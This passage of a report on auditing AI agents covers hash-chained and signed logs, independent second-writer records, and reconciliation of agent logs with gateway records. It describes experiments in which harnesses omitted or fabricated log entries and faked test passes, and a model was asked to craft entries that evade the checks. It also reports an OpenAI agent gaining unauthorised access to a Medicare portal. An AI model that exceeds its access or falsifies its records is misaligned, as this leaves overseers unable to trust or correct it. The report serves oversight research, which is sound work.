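| C | A confirmation and a delivery, but no grant in a complete log | This email violated P-7; March claim contradicted |
| D | No grant in the surviving records, and part of the grant log is lost | This email is undecidable |
| E | The gateway lists four emails, the agent's log only three | The fourth email is undecidable |

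In state A, the auditor learns that the agent's email permission was too broad and that the firm configured an approval step. The auditor cannot tell from the configuration what happened in March, because a configuration contains no emails.

State B adds an email sent on 4 March. The authorization server recorded a user's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged its delivery at 10:02:15. All three records have the same recipient and attachment hash. The email complied, but the claim about March remains open until the auditor matches every other delivery to a grant.

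In state C, the agent emailed an attachment to a press address on 6 March. Its chat interface logged a confirmation under the user's account, but the authorization server had no matching grant. Since P-7 requires a grant, this email contradicts the March claim. The verdict does not prove that the user did not intend to send the email.

State D concerns an email whose log entry lists no grant and has no correlation identifier. The authorization server's log for that hour was lost during a storage migration. The lost log may have contained the grant, so an auditor would be wrong to report a violation of P-7. The auditor can report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

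The loss could also affect state C. P-7 allows a person to approve a batch of documents in advance, so a grant for the email of 6 March might date from several days earlier. If the lost hour fell within that period, the grant log would be incomplete for this email, and the verdict would change to undecidable. Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem by stating that the log in state C is complete for the period in which someone could have issued the grant. A real auditor would have to establish that the log is complete.

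In state E, the agent's log is signed and passes verification, but the gateway recorded a fourth email from the agent's account that isn't in the log. The agent may have sent it without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the gateway record which program sent each email, which would help settle the question next time.

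### Why one exception can refute a claim

One external email without a valid grant is enough to refute the claim that every external email had one. If the agent sent 400 external emails in March and 399 had valid grants, the claim is still false.

To support the claim that every email the agent sent had a grant, an auditor needs evidence that no email is missing from the record. The agent's own log can't provide this evidence. If it lists 400 emails, all with grants, it would look the same even if the agent had sent another email without logging it. The gateway's log can provide the evidence if no email can bypass the gateway.

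Financial auditors often examine a sample and disregard errors too small to matter, but Zhao and colleagues leave sampling and materiality aside. Under their definitions, a violation in a sample refutes the claim, while a clean sample leaves it undecidable. If one of 400 emails broke the rule, a random sample of 40 would have a 10% chance of including it. An operator who cannot check every email could instead claim that at least 99% had a grant. A sample could support that claim, but evaluating it would require a different decision rule.

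Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, found a similar asymmetry in rules about purpose. In their example, a physician who may share a patient's record only for treatment sends an X-ray to a private practice that he owns. The auditor compares every course of action that could have produced the log with those that someone interested only in treatment would choose. If none match, the physician broke the rule.

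If the X-ray had already given a diagnosis, sending it on added nothing to the treatment, so the auditor finds a violation. If it had not, the auditor cannot tell whether the physician sent it on for treatment or for the fee, because either purpose would explain the action. Tschantz and colleagues consider proving compliance with such a rule "practically impossible".

If the rule forbids acting for profit, the asymmetry reverses. The auditor can prove compliance by showing that nobody seeking profit would have acted this way, but cannot prove a violation. So which verdict is easier to reach depends on the policy's wording.

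This method assumes that the person plans well, which is risky with AI agents. An agent that sends a file needlessly because it misread its instructions would appear to have pursued a forbidden purpose. The auditor could report that the action did not serve the permitted purpose, but would need more evidence to say what the agent was trying to do.

### Evidence before, during and after a run

An auditor who waits for more evidence can ask more questions but won't necessarily answer them well. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 auditing methods, from simple rules to language models, on evidence from before, during and after a run. It shares authors with *Auditable Agents*, so the two are not independent.

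| Evidence | Question | Test data | Trivial baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration before the run | Which permissions does the task not need? | 1,187 configurations | F1 of 0.601 | F1 of 0.695 for a language model |
| Steps so far | Will the run fail? | 376 coding runs and 660 customer-service runs | AUC of about 0.5 | Best average AUC of 0.818 for coding and 0.645 for customer service |
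| Finished log | Which step was the decisive mistake? | 126 failed runs | 11.9% correct | 45.2% correct for GPT-5.5 |

F1 ranges from 0 to 1, and missed problems and false alarms both lower it. AUC is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. The rows use different data and questions, so their scores are not comparable and do not show that configurations are better evidence than finished logs.

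Before a run, a method that flagged every permission as excessive scored 0.601, which makes a score of 0.695 less impressive. Agreement between two language models also determined the correct answers for 661 of the configurations. In one of the six data sources, the permission that the task needed always came first in the list. A rule that flagged everything after the first item found all 510 excess permissions there with no false alarms and without using their names. A high score on such data gives a buyer little evidence of how a method would perform elsewhere.

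Only the test of unfinished runs changes the amount of evidence while keeping the data, question and scoring the same. On the coding runs, a method that used the links between steps scored 0.742 after a quarter of the run and 0.804 at the end. However, a method that used only the size of the log scored 0.794 after a quarter, by a slightly different calculation. Failed coding runs tended to be shorter, and the researchers cut each log at a quarter of its eventual length, so its size indicated how long the full run would be, which is information a live monitor would not have.

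On the customer-service runs, no method reached 0.70 at any stage, even with the complete log. Zhao, Li and colleagues point out that a low score alone does not show whether the record lacks the necessary evidence or the method fails to use it.

Newer models did little better than GPT-5.5 at finding the decisive mistake in finished logs. In repeated tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 found it in 45% to 50% of the failed runs. The main test cut each step to 1,500 characters, so GPT-5.5 may have missed some mistakes because the relevant text had been cut. Even so, the results are a reason not to rely on a language model to assign responsibility from a log. An auditor can still check whether an email had a grant by comparing the recipient, the hash and the time of approval.

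## What a signed log proves and what it can omit

An auditor can compare an email with its grant only if the log contains the email, and can trust the result only if nobody has altered the log. A log has integrity if nobody has changed it since the software wrote it, and it is complete if it contains every event that it should. Zhao and colleagues note that operators often offer signed logs as audit trails. But software can hash or sign only entries that exist, so hashing and signing protect a log's integrity, not its completeness.

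### A hash chain with four entries

In a hash chain, each entry carries a hash computed from its own text and the hash of the entry before it. With eₙ for the text of entry n, hₙ for its hash and ‖ for joining two pieces of text, the rule is:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

H is a public hash function such as SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash under such a function. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value. The table shows an invented run of the customer-email agent, with hashes shortened to four characters.

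| No. | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00, read customer record | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:01, emailed the record to an outside address | 7c1e | b204 |
| 3 | 10:02, saved a draft reply | b204 | 59ad |
| 4 | 10:03, run finished | 59ad | e3f6 |

An auditor verifies the log by recomputing each hash from the start and comparing it with the stored value.

If someone later replaces the outside address in entry 2 with the customer's own, the auditor's calculation for that entry will no longer give b204, so the edit will be visible. The editor could replace b204 with the new value, but then entry 3 would fail the check, because its hash depends on b204. To hide the change, the editor would have to recompute the hashes of entries 2, 3 and 4.

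Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can do that, because the hash function is public. The same person could also delete entry 2 and rebuild the chain from the other three:

| No. | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00, read customer record | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:02, saved a draft reply | 7c1e | 1f80 |
| 3 | 10:03, run finished | 1f80 | c65b |

All three hashes verify.

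Now suppose nobody tampered with the log, but the harness never wrote an entry for the email. The log would have the same three entries and end in the same hash. An auditor who has only this file can't tell whether someone deleted the email's entry, the harness never wrote one, or the agent sent no email.

A chain also protects only the fields in the hash. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a log in which each hash covers the writer, the position in the sequence, the type of event, a reference and the content, but not the time. Someone with permission to edit that database could change a time without breaking the chain. Dai's group relied on database permissions to prevent this, but note that adding the time to the hash would be a tiny change. An auditor who needs to know whether an approval came before an email should check that the hash covers the times.

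### Signatures and outside witnesses

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If the harness signs every entry along with its hash, an intruder without the key cannot rebuild the chain unnoticed. An operator who holds the key can still delete the email, rebuild the chain and sign it again.

An outside witness makes this much harder. After entry 4, the harness sends the witness the entry count, 4, and the latest hash, e3f6. The witness stores both and doesn't need to see the text of the entries. If the operator later supplies the rebuilt log, which has three entries and ends in c65b, neither value matches. The count also reveals whether an operator has cut entries off the end of a log, which leaves a shorter chain that verifies on its own.

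The protection depends on how often the harness reports to the witness. If it had last reported after entry 1, the witness would hold only 1 and 7c1e. The rebuilt log also begins with 7c1e, so the comparison would show no mismatch.

| What happened | Hash chain alone | Chain with signatures | Chain with an outside witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edited entry 2 and left the other hashes alone | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
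| Someone deleted entry 2 and rebuilt the chain | Not exposed | Exposed only if that person lacked the key | Exposed if the harness had reported entry 2 before the deletion |
| The harness never wrote an entry for the email | Not exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |

The auditing architecture of Kuehlewind and Birkholz uses a transparency log, an append-only register that issues a receipt for each record. Once the log has issued a receipt, nobody can deny that the record existed in that form. The architecture also uses attestation, which is evidence about the software and configuration that produced a record, to address whether the record is authentic. Neither the log nor attestation addresses whether another record should have existed.

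### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log on a scale from 0 to 3:

| Level | Protection | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change entries without detection |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes link them |
| 2 | Hash-chained | A change to one entry invalidates the links after it |
| 3 | Signed | An outsider can verify entries or batches without relying on the original system |

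Each level has conditions that an auditor should check. An append-only database's protection depends on who administers it, because the owner can usually switch it off. Signatures on separate entries don't reveal a deletion unless a chain or a count connects the entries. Aegis, the tool that checks calls before they run, both chains and signs its records, and Nian's group place it at level 3.

The scale measures how well an operator protects the entries, not whether any are missing, so the three-entry log without the email could reach the top level. Dai and colleagues instead rank records by who writes them. A log that the harness chains or signs itself reaches only the second of their five levels, and the higher levels require a record from outside the harness.

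The study examined the source code of 16 open-source agent frameworks and placed 14 on the bottom level and two on the next. None had a record from outside the harness. A language model made these assessments, citing files and line numbers, and the study left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code. The results therefore describe what the open frameworks provide, and a company that uses one may keep other records elsewhere.

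### Why two histories must receive the same verdict

Zhao and colleagues prove that protecting a log cannot make up for a missing entry. Consider the claim that every external email had a grant, and two possible histories of the same month:

| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent with a grant | a and b | a and b |
| Emails sent without a grant | None | c |
| Emails in the agent's log | a and b | a and b |
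| Is the claim true? | Yes | No |

In history 2, the agent sent email c without recording it. The agent's log has the same entries in both histories, so an auditor who reads only that log has to give both the same verdict. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in history 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in history 1.

A rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. The same-records lemma states that if a claim is true in one history and false in another, and a sound rule reads the same records in both, the rule must return "undecidable".

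Three corollaries follow. The coverage corollary applies when the agent could always have taken one more forbidden action without changing any independent record. A sound rule can then never return "supported" for the claim that the agent took no forbidden action. If the claim is false, that verdict is wrong. If the claim is true, adding a forbidden action produces a history with the same records in which the claim is false, so the lemma rules out the verdict.

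According to the integrity corollary, this holds even when the agent's own entries are signed, hash-chained and witnessed by an outside party. Email c is not among those entries, so omitting it changes neither their signatures nor the hash that the witness holds.

The authorization corollary applies the same reasoning to approvals. Suppose a policy requires a person to approve each email's recipient and attachment. If only the agent records the approval, or if the independent record omits the recipient, the records could be the same even if nobody had approved that email, so no sound rule can conclude from them that a person did.

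The proof depends on a simplified model with these assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may leave actions out.
- It never records an action that it did not take.
- Independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them.
- The audited party cannot alter or forge the independent records.
- An approval recorded for a signed-in account comes from the account's holder.

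The proof depends mostly on the strict definition of a sound rule, which must never be wrong. An auditor who has tested the harness thoroughly might reasonably think that a missing email is unlikely. The lemma allows that judgement, but the evidence for it comes from the tests, not the signed log.

### Second writers

The lemma does not apply if there is a record that would differ between the two histories. A second writer, which is a party or component outside the agent's control that keeps its own record of the same actions, can provide one. Kuehlewind and Birkholz want tools and services to record each request "as observed at the boundary, not as reported by the Agent".

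| Second writer | What its record can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Mail gateway | Which messages passed through it, to whom and with which attachments | Whether anyone approved them |
| Authorization server | Which grants it issued, for what and when | Whether the agent used them |
| Receiving system, such as a bank | What arrived and what changed | What the user had asked for |
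| Model provider | What the harness sent to the model and what came back | What the tools then did |

The claim that every external email had a grant therefore needs both the gateway's record and the authorization server's.

Zhao and colleagues recommend naming a second writer for every class of consequential action and routinely comparing its record with the agent's log. They also want the second writer to keep only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and storage, because a second copy of every email would create its own privacy risk.

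### Reconciling four deliveries with three log entries

Reconciliation means matching two records item by item, in both directions. An auditor looks up each entry from the agent's log in the gateway's record to test whether the logged emails went out, and looks up each of the gateway's deliveries in the log to test whether the log omitted any. Financial auditors call the property tested by the first check occurrence and the second completeness.

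In the following invented example, an agent's log for one day lists three external emails, but the gateway's record lists four. The characters after each recipient are a shortened hash of the attachment.

| Agent's log | Gateway's record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:10, lawyer, 3f | 09:10, lawyer, 3f | Match |
| 11:42, accountant, a8 | 11:42, accountant, d7 | Attachments differ |
| No entry | 13:20, newspaper, 3f | Missing from the log |
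| 15:05, bank, c1 | No delivery | Missing from the gateway |
| No entry | 17:55, lawyer, e4 | Missing from the log |

The totals differ by one, but four of the five rows contain a discrepancy. Checking only the log's entries against the gateway would have found the changed attachment and the missing delivery to the bank, but not the email to the newspaper, which had the same attachment as the email to the lawyer.

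Each discrepancy has several possible explanations. Mail software may have converted the accountant's file to another format after the agent logged it. The harness may have logged the email to the bank when it issued the send command, which then failed. Another program may have used the agent's account to write to the newspaper, which could also explain the unlogged email in the document-agent case. The auditor has to follow up each discrepancy. Matching messages by a shared identifier would be more reliable than matching them by time and recipient.

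### When the second writer errs or the agent can bypass it

If the second writer misses events, the auditor again cannot support a claim about the whole month. For example, if the gateway's logging failed for an hour, a forbidden email could have gone out during that hour without changing any record, which is the situation the coverage corollary describes. The auditor could still support a claim limited to the rest of the month.

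A second writer that records events wrongly creates the opposite risk. If the gateway attributes another program's email to the agent, the auditor may find a violation that the agent did not commit. The model excludes both kinds of error by assumption, so in practice someone has to test the gateway as well as the agent.

The coverage corollary also applies if the agent can bypass the gateway, for instance by putting a file on a public web page instead of emailing it. Perfect gateway records would then support a claim about emails that passed through the gateway, but not a claim that no customer data left the firm. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe their conditions as necessary but not sufficient.

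The second writer may also share an interest with the audited party. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn of collusion when the software that hosts an agent also records its actions. They propose either using an independent recorder or registering the records with a transparency log. By the integrity corollary, registration is the weaker option. It stops a colluding recorder from changing a record later, but only an independent recorder could reveal an email that the host never submitted.

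### The Hearsay experiment

Dai and colleagues tested whether a second writer detects false records. They ran coding agents in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and kept a separate log, which they call the ledger, outside the harness. A proxy between the harness and the language model recorded every request and reply. Another component recorded every process the agent started and every file that changed.

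Two automatic checks compared the ledger with the harness's record. One looked for messages and tool calls in the ledger that were missing from the record, which may be omissions. The other looked for text in the record that was missing from the ledger, which may be fabricated or altered.

The main test of hash chains used aider, an open-source coding assistant, with a chain added over its record. The researchers then modified aider to write false records while it was running. In 14 runs, it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a statement, which the model had never made, that all the tests had passed.

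The harness's hash chain verified in all 28 runs, so it flagged none of the faults. The two outside checks together flagged all 28 and raised no alarm on 28 unmodified aider records.

The chain hashed whatever the harness wrote, so it was bound to verify, and one run would have shown this failure as well as 28 did. Zhao and colleagues assume in their model that the audited party never invents an action, so the model does not cover the fabricated statements. A chain does not protect against invented entries either.

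The ledger's perfect score is weaker evidence because the test used one harness and two kinds of fault, and the researchers knew in advance what was false. Even if the 28 runs were a random sample of possible faults, a method that misses about one fault in ten could plausibly have caught them all. The test shows that an outside log can expose faults that an internal chain cannot, but not how often it would do so elsewhere.

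### Larger tests and real omissions

Dai and colleagues then tested the checks on records from all five coding harnesses in the study. They made copies of genuine records, each with one passage removed, changed or added, and ran the checks on one record at a time, as an auditor would.

| Test | Altered records reported | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five harnesses with DeepSeek V4 | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
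| Three harnesses with GPT-5.5 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The single false alarm in the first row makes the checks look more accurate than they were, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions, which tell the checks what harmless text to ignore, after reading the records. With only the exemptions named beforehand, the checks would have flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. The researchers finalized all the rules before the GPT-5.5 runs began, so the second row is better evidence.

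Reading a record carefully was a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. When language models and people looked for alterations in an earlier set of 115 records, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. The human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% and 10%. When asked directly whether the aider records were faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 doubted 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 faithful ones, which is little better than guessing.

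The ledger also revealed omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When GPT-5.5 sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for another, but its saved record contained neither the reply nor the rejection. The record also omitted calls with an argument that the harness did not accept. In all, 37 of the 412 tool calls the model sent (9%) were missing from the saved records, affecting 19 of 28 runs, yet a signature on those records would still have verified. The harness had rejected most of the missing calls, so the gaps mainly hid attempts rather than completed actions.

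### What the ledger could not see

The second writer's position determined what it could expose. In a further test, Dai and colleagues modified a harness to change a failing test's output to a pass before sending it to the model. The false result reached the model, the harness's record and the part of the ledger that recorded the model's traffic. The other part of the ledger had the test program's exit code, which indicates success or failure. That part exposed the false result in all 11 runs in which a test had failed, and raised no alarm in 14 unmodified runs.

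For an email agent, the gateway's record of a delivery would play the part of the exit code.

The researchers also gave a language model the checking rules and asked it to add false entries that the checks would miss. The original checks caught 65 of its 100 attempts. After a small repair, they caught all 50 attempts in the second round but raised a few more false alarms. An operator should therefore expect to revise such rules when someone tries to get around them.

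All the tasks were programming tasks of at most seven minutes, and one team ran the sandbox. The ledger and the harness handled the same text, which made exact matching possible. A payment agent and a bank may describe the same payment in different words, so their records would be harder to reconcile.

The proof requires that the agent cannot avoid the second writer, which was easier to ensure in a sandbox than it would be in an office. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the proxy was the only way out of the agent's network, and no other outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. An employee's agent that needs the web, email and several cloud services has many more routes that must be controlled.

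The operator also controlled the ledger and could have rewritten it. Dai's group therefore checked it against the model provider's records, which the operator could not alter. The provider's copies of all 708 model calls in these runs were identical to the ledger's. When the group later added the other two harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. Those copies also matched, but an auditor would have had to trust the operator's ledger for the other 158.

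## Why gaps open in ordinary operation

Tool calls are missing from SWE-agent's records because the harness did not save rejected replies, not because anyone tried to hide them. Gaps also open when someone updates a tool, a server crashes or a manager uses a chat message to approve an email.

### Changes without a version entry

An agent depends on parts that other people maintain. The provider can change which model a name refers to, a colleague can edit the prompt in a web form, and the owner of a tool can rewrite its description. If these changes bypass the operator's release process, nothing prompts anyone to write a version entry.

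Suppose the customer-email agent looks up addresses with a tool called "find contact". On Tuesday, the team that runs the tool adds press contacts to the directory and updates the tool's description. On Wednesday, the agent emails a journalist with the same surname as a customer. The log has the same tool name on both days, so the investigator starts by looking for a fault in the agent.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference architecture for securing agents, places a gateway between agents and their tools. When someone approves a tool, the gateway stores a hash of the tool's description and input format. It also logs every call with a trace identifier. A different hash on Wednesday would have pointed to the change. But if the team had added the press contacts without changing the description, the hashes would have matched.

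The harness can log a hash of the prompt text it sends with each call and the exact model identifier the provider returns, so no one has to remember to record a change. A model change still goes unrecorded if the provider keeps the same identifier.

### Context that the model no longer had

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long run the harness may drop old messages or replace them with a summary. The model then works from less information than the log contains.

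Suppose a user tells the agent at step 3 not to contact the press. At step 120, the harness replaces the first 100 steps in the model's context with a summary that omits this instruction. At step 150, the agent emails a newspaper. An auditor who reads the full conversation would conclude that the agent ignored the instruction, although the model no longer had it. If the harness also overwrote the stored conversation with the summary, the auditor would find no record of the instruction.

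Storing the complete input of every model call would show exactly what the model received, but it would take a lot of storage. If each step adds 20 KB and the harness resends the whole history every time, the inputs of a 200-step run total 20 KB × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or 402 MB, of which only 4 MB is new text. A harness can avoid most of the repetition by storing each message once, including the summary, and logging which messages the model received in each call and in what order.

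### Sub-agents and parallel runs without a parent

A trace connects a sub-agent to its parent only if the parent passes on its identifier. The identifier can disappear when the parent puts a task in a queue for another server, or when the sub-agent uses a different framework that starts a new trace. Without it, if two runs each start five sub-agents in the same second and one of the ten downloads the whole customer table, the auditor may be unable to tell whose request led to the download.

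The operator can make the database refuse any call without a run identifier. If a programmer leaves out the link, the mistake then causes an error the same day, when it is easy to fix. This check doesn't establish that the identifier is correct, so a sub-agent that reuses an old one would still attach its actions to the wrong run. Nian and colleagues list the wider problem of recording the whole chain of responsibility across frameworks that do not share an event format as unsolved.

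Runs can also influence each other without a parent link. Nian and colleagues cite work on agents that serve several users from shared storage, where material meant for one user can appear in another's run even without an attack. Neither run started the other, so a complete trace tree would not connect them. To find the source, the auditor needs to know which earlier run wrote each stored item the agent read.

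### Approvals in chat

People often approve things wherever they are already talking. A manager may write "looks good" about a draft in a team chat, and an employee then tells the agent to go ahead. The agent's log records only the employee's instruction, while the approval stays in the chat. If the employee later edits the draft, the manager's message doesn't show which version the manager saw.

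A review screen that shows the exact action avoids this, if people use it. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a system in which the agent pauses before a risky call and waits up to five minutes for a reviewer. A manager in a meeting could easily miss that window, and the team might go back to reviewing actions in chat. For such teams, the software could post the request in the chat with a hash of the draft and copy the reply into the log.

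Some actions never reach an approval step. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) includes timings from a working product that prepares quarterly reports. When the agent followed the fixed procedure for a report, its tool calls did not pass through the approval component, so the researchers had no approval times to measure. A log written only by that component would have been empty for those runs, and an auditor could have wrongly concluded that the agent had done nothing.

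### Agents that nobody registered

Auditors won't ask for the logs of an agent they don't know exists. Elsayed and Jones describe "agent sprawl", in which employees without technical training build agents with simple tools and some companies end up with thousands. Nearly all the practitioners they interviewed wanted an inventory before anything else. It would list which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active.

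The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance* recommends a similar registry and warns that people may stop updating it once an agent is live. It advises operators to automate updates and review all their agents every quarter. Even then, the registry covers only agents that a person or program has entered. Operators can look for the others by comparing the registry with the list of accounts that send requests to their company's model provider.

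### Crashes before the log is saved

Programs often hold log entries in memory and save them in batches, because this is faster than saving each one. If the server fails between batches, the unsaved entries are lost, and these cover the moments investigators most want to see. A payment agent could send an order to the bank at 14:03:07 and crash a second later, leaving a log that ends at 14:03:00.

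The harness can save an entry before each action and wait until the storage system confirms it. The operator then has to decide what the agent should do when the storage system is down. If the agent carries on, it acts without a record, and if it stops, a storage fault halts the work. Stopping makes sense for an agent that makes payments, but perhaps not for one that summarises the news.

*Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed permissions on agents, proposes a test for this. The researchers would restart the recording component or take the decision service offline while an agent works, then calculate what share of the calls that reached the tools were logged. Their target is 100%, and they would treat any missing call as a defect. They present no results, but an operator could run the same test before deploying an agent.

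### Work that crosses companies

When someone pastes an agent's text into a report or support ticket, the run identifier is usually not copied with it. In work that spans several vendors, each may hold only part of the trace. Nian and colleagues therefore consider missing metadata normal in such work. Elsayed and Jones interviewed a practitioner who worried that an outside agent could reach a fourth or fifth party without authorisation.

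Suppose a company's agent asks a travel agency's agent for a hotel room, and the agency's agent books it through a hotel platform. The guest arrives to find a reservation for the wrong date. The date could have changed at either handover, and the three companies number their runs differently.

Even logs from a single project can be hard to combine. In two industrial projects, Waltersdorfer and colleagues found records in several formats, produced by software written in Python, R and Java. One project used a central platform to manage consent and access to health data from several small providers, so auditors had one place to look. Independent companies seldom have such a platform, but they can agree to put the same reference, such as the booking number, in every message and log entry. If all three companies hand over their logs, an auditor could then use the reference to join them.

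### Replaying a run

Rerunning a task seldom fills a gap in the record, because the model's replies and the agent's surroundings change between runs. Even if the operator turns off random sampling, small rounding differences on the provider's servers can change a word in the model's reply. The agent could also repeat real actions, such as sending emails, unless the operator replaces the real tools with copies.

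Small differences accumulate over a long run. If each step in a 200-step run had a 99% chance of matching the original, all the steps would match in about 13% of repeats.

A harness can avoid this by feeding the recorded model and tool replies back into the software. But that requires a log of all those replies, so it can't recover missing ones. Repeated runs are more useful for testing an explanation. If the agent emails the outsider in 18 of 20 runs, the investigator learns that this configuration tends to do so, but not whether it did so on the day in question.

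### How common the gaps are

There is little direct evidence on how often these gaps occur in deployed agents. In one count, 9% of tool calls were missing from SWE-agent's records, but that count covered only one harness with one model.

Nian and colleagues approached the question indirectly, using a report from Agent Audit, a tool from their own group that checks code for security weaknesses without running it. The report covered six open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. Agent Audit reported 617 findings and rated 269 (44%) as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it, which could let an attacker run commands or extract data.

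They caution that these are "security measurements, not direct auditability metrics", but argue that a project that neglects basic security probably doesn't keep good records either. That is plausible, but input checks and logging are separate features, and a tool can have either without the other. The scan did not count missing approvals, retries or parent links.

Some of the 617 findings may also be false alarms. The group's scan of OpenClaw with a later version of Agent Audit produced 680 findings, and automatic sorting marked 615 (90.4%) as likely false positives. Most of these arose because OpenClaw trusts its extensions by design, so the share may differ for the six projects. For those projects, the 134 findings in the highest confidence tier are a safer figure than the total.

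### The delay that recording adds

Checking and recording every call takes time. Yuan and colleagues sent calls through a local installation of Aegis and measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, though a chart in the same paper gives 8.1. They timed the extraction of the call, the request to the gateway, the classification and the policy check. For 99% of calls, the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds.

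At 8.3 milliseconds each, 200 calls add about 1.7 seconds to a run. But the listed steps do not include signing or saving the entry, and a gateway on a distant server would take longer to reach. Two other projects measured how long it takes to write an entry.

| System | What the time covers | Median | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Extraction, request to the gateway, classification, policy check | 8.3 ms | 1,000 calls on a local installation |
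| *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) | Whole check, including 1.2 ms to hash and write the entry | 12.4 ms | 10,000 simulated traces |
| *Persona-Execution Separation* | Writing one audit entry to a database | 6.34 ms | 20 writes in a working product |

All three delays are small compared with a model's response time, but more thorough checks could take much longer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives a range of tens to hundreds of milliseconds for checking the task's scope, the delegation chain and the origin of each argument. At 100 milliseconds per call, these checks would add 20 seconds to a run with 200 calls.

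An operator could save time by skipping checks on low-stakes calls, but the same paper warns that an attacker could exploit this. Skipping checks can also leave accidental gaps in the log if the component that checks each call also writes its log entry. The operator should therefore log every call, checked or not. Aegis cannot record calls made outside the software it monitors, for example by a script that contacts a service directly.

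### Reading 200,000 steps a day

Agent records are much easier to store than to read. An operator with 1,000 runs a day, each with 200 steps of 20 KB, would produce 4 GB a day, or about 1.5 TB a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. But at one step a minute, reading a day's 200,000 steps would take over 3,300 hours, or more than 400 people working eight hours each.

Software therefore has to read the log first. It can check exact rules quickly, but even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless calls in its developers' test. If all 200,000 steps were harmless calls, the same rate would produce 2,400 false alarms a day, or 40 hours of reading.

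Language models can also look for mistakes that no rule describes. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues released the Who&When benchmark in 2025 to test this on 184 failed runs by groups of agents. Its answer key identifies the agent responsible and the step with the decisive mistake. Nian, Cao and colleagues tried three ways of reading such runs with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, in *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026).

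| How the model read the log | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54% | 13% |
| One step at a time | 35% | 26% |
| By repeatedly halving the log | 44% | 24% |

Having the model read everything at once worked best for finding the agent but worst for finding the step. Later models were better at finding the step, but even the newest ones in the CatchBench comparison missed the decisive mistake in at least half of the failed runs. The main CatchBench test shortened each step to less than a tenth of the 20 KB in the example above, so its results may not carry over to full logs. A person can therefore use a model's answer to decide where to start reading, but still has to check it.

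### The Medicare portal

Harm can also go unnoticed for weeks because nobody reads the records. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the agent was researching public medical spending at the time. OpenAI said that its models had taken actions it did not intend and that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records.

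The Geek's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал сайт австралийского правительства*, a Russian-language report, dates the access to 18 June, during OpenAI's internal tests. It states that OpenAI found the incident in August while reviewing its models' behaviour, so on that account no alarm at the time prompted the discovery. The August date rests on this brief report and is less certain than the date on which OpenAI notified the government, which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese himself gave as 10 September.

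If The Geek's dates are right, 84 days passed between the access and the notice. OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to discover the incident, depending on which day in August it did so, and the remaining 10 to 40 to notify the government. The portal's operator could have noticed the access independently, but the government's systems did not detect it, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why. Drawing on emails and texts, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also points to delays in Canberra.

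These delays would barely affect Nian and colleagues' measure of detection time, which stops as soon as the record could reveal a violation. If OpenAI's log contained the access from 18 June, the measured delay would be close to zero, even though nobody found it until August. Operators should therefore also measure how long it takes for someone to examine the evidence and for the affected party to hear about it. Late review also risks losing the evidence, because a log kept for only 30 days would have been gone before the August review.

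### Recovering authorship when the logs are gone

Even when no log survives, an auditor may still be able to tell which agent wrote which text if the agents marked their text with the secret-key method. Nian, Cao and colleagues call this method implicit execution tracing. Before a model picks each token, it scores every candidate, and the method slightly adjusts these scores in a pattern that depends on the agent's key and the preceding text. In tests on arithmetic and school mathematics, the adjustments did not significantly change how many answers were correct.

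An auditor with a register of the keys can compare the text with each agent's pattern. For every token j and agent a, the auditor calculates a value xⱼ(a), which tends to be higher if that agent wrote the token. A single token proves little, so the auditor averages the values over a window of w tokens, beginning at position t:

f(t, a) = (1/w) × the sum of xⱼ(a) for j from t to t + w − 1

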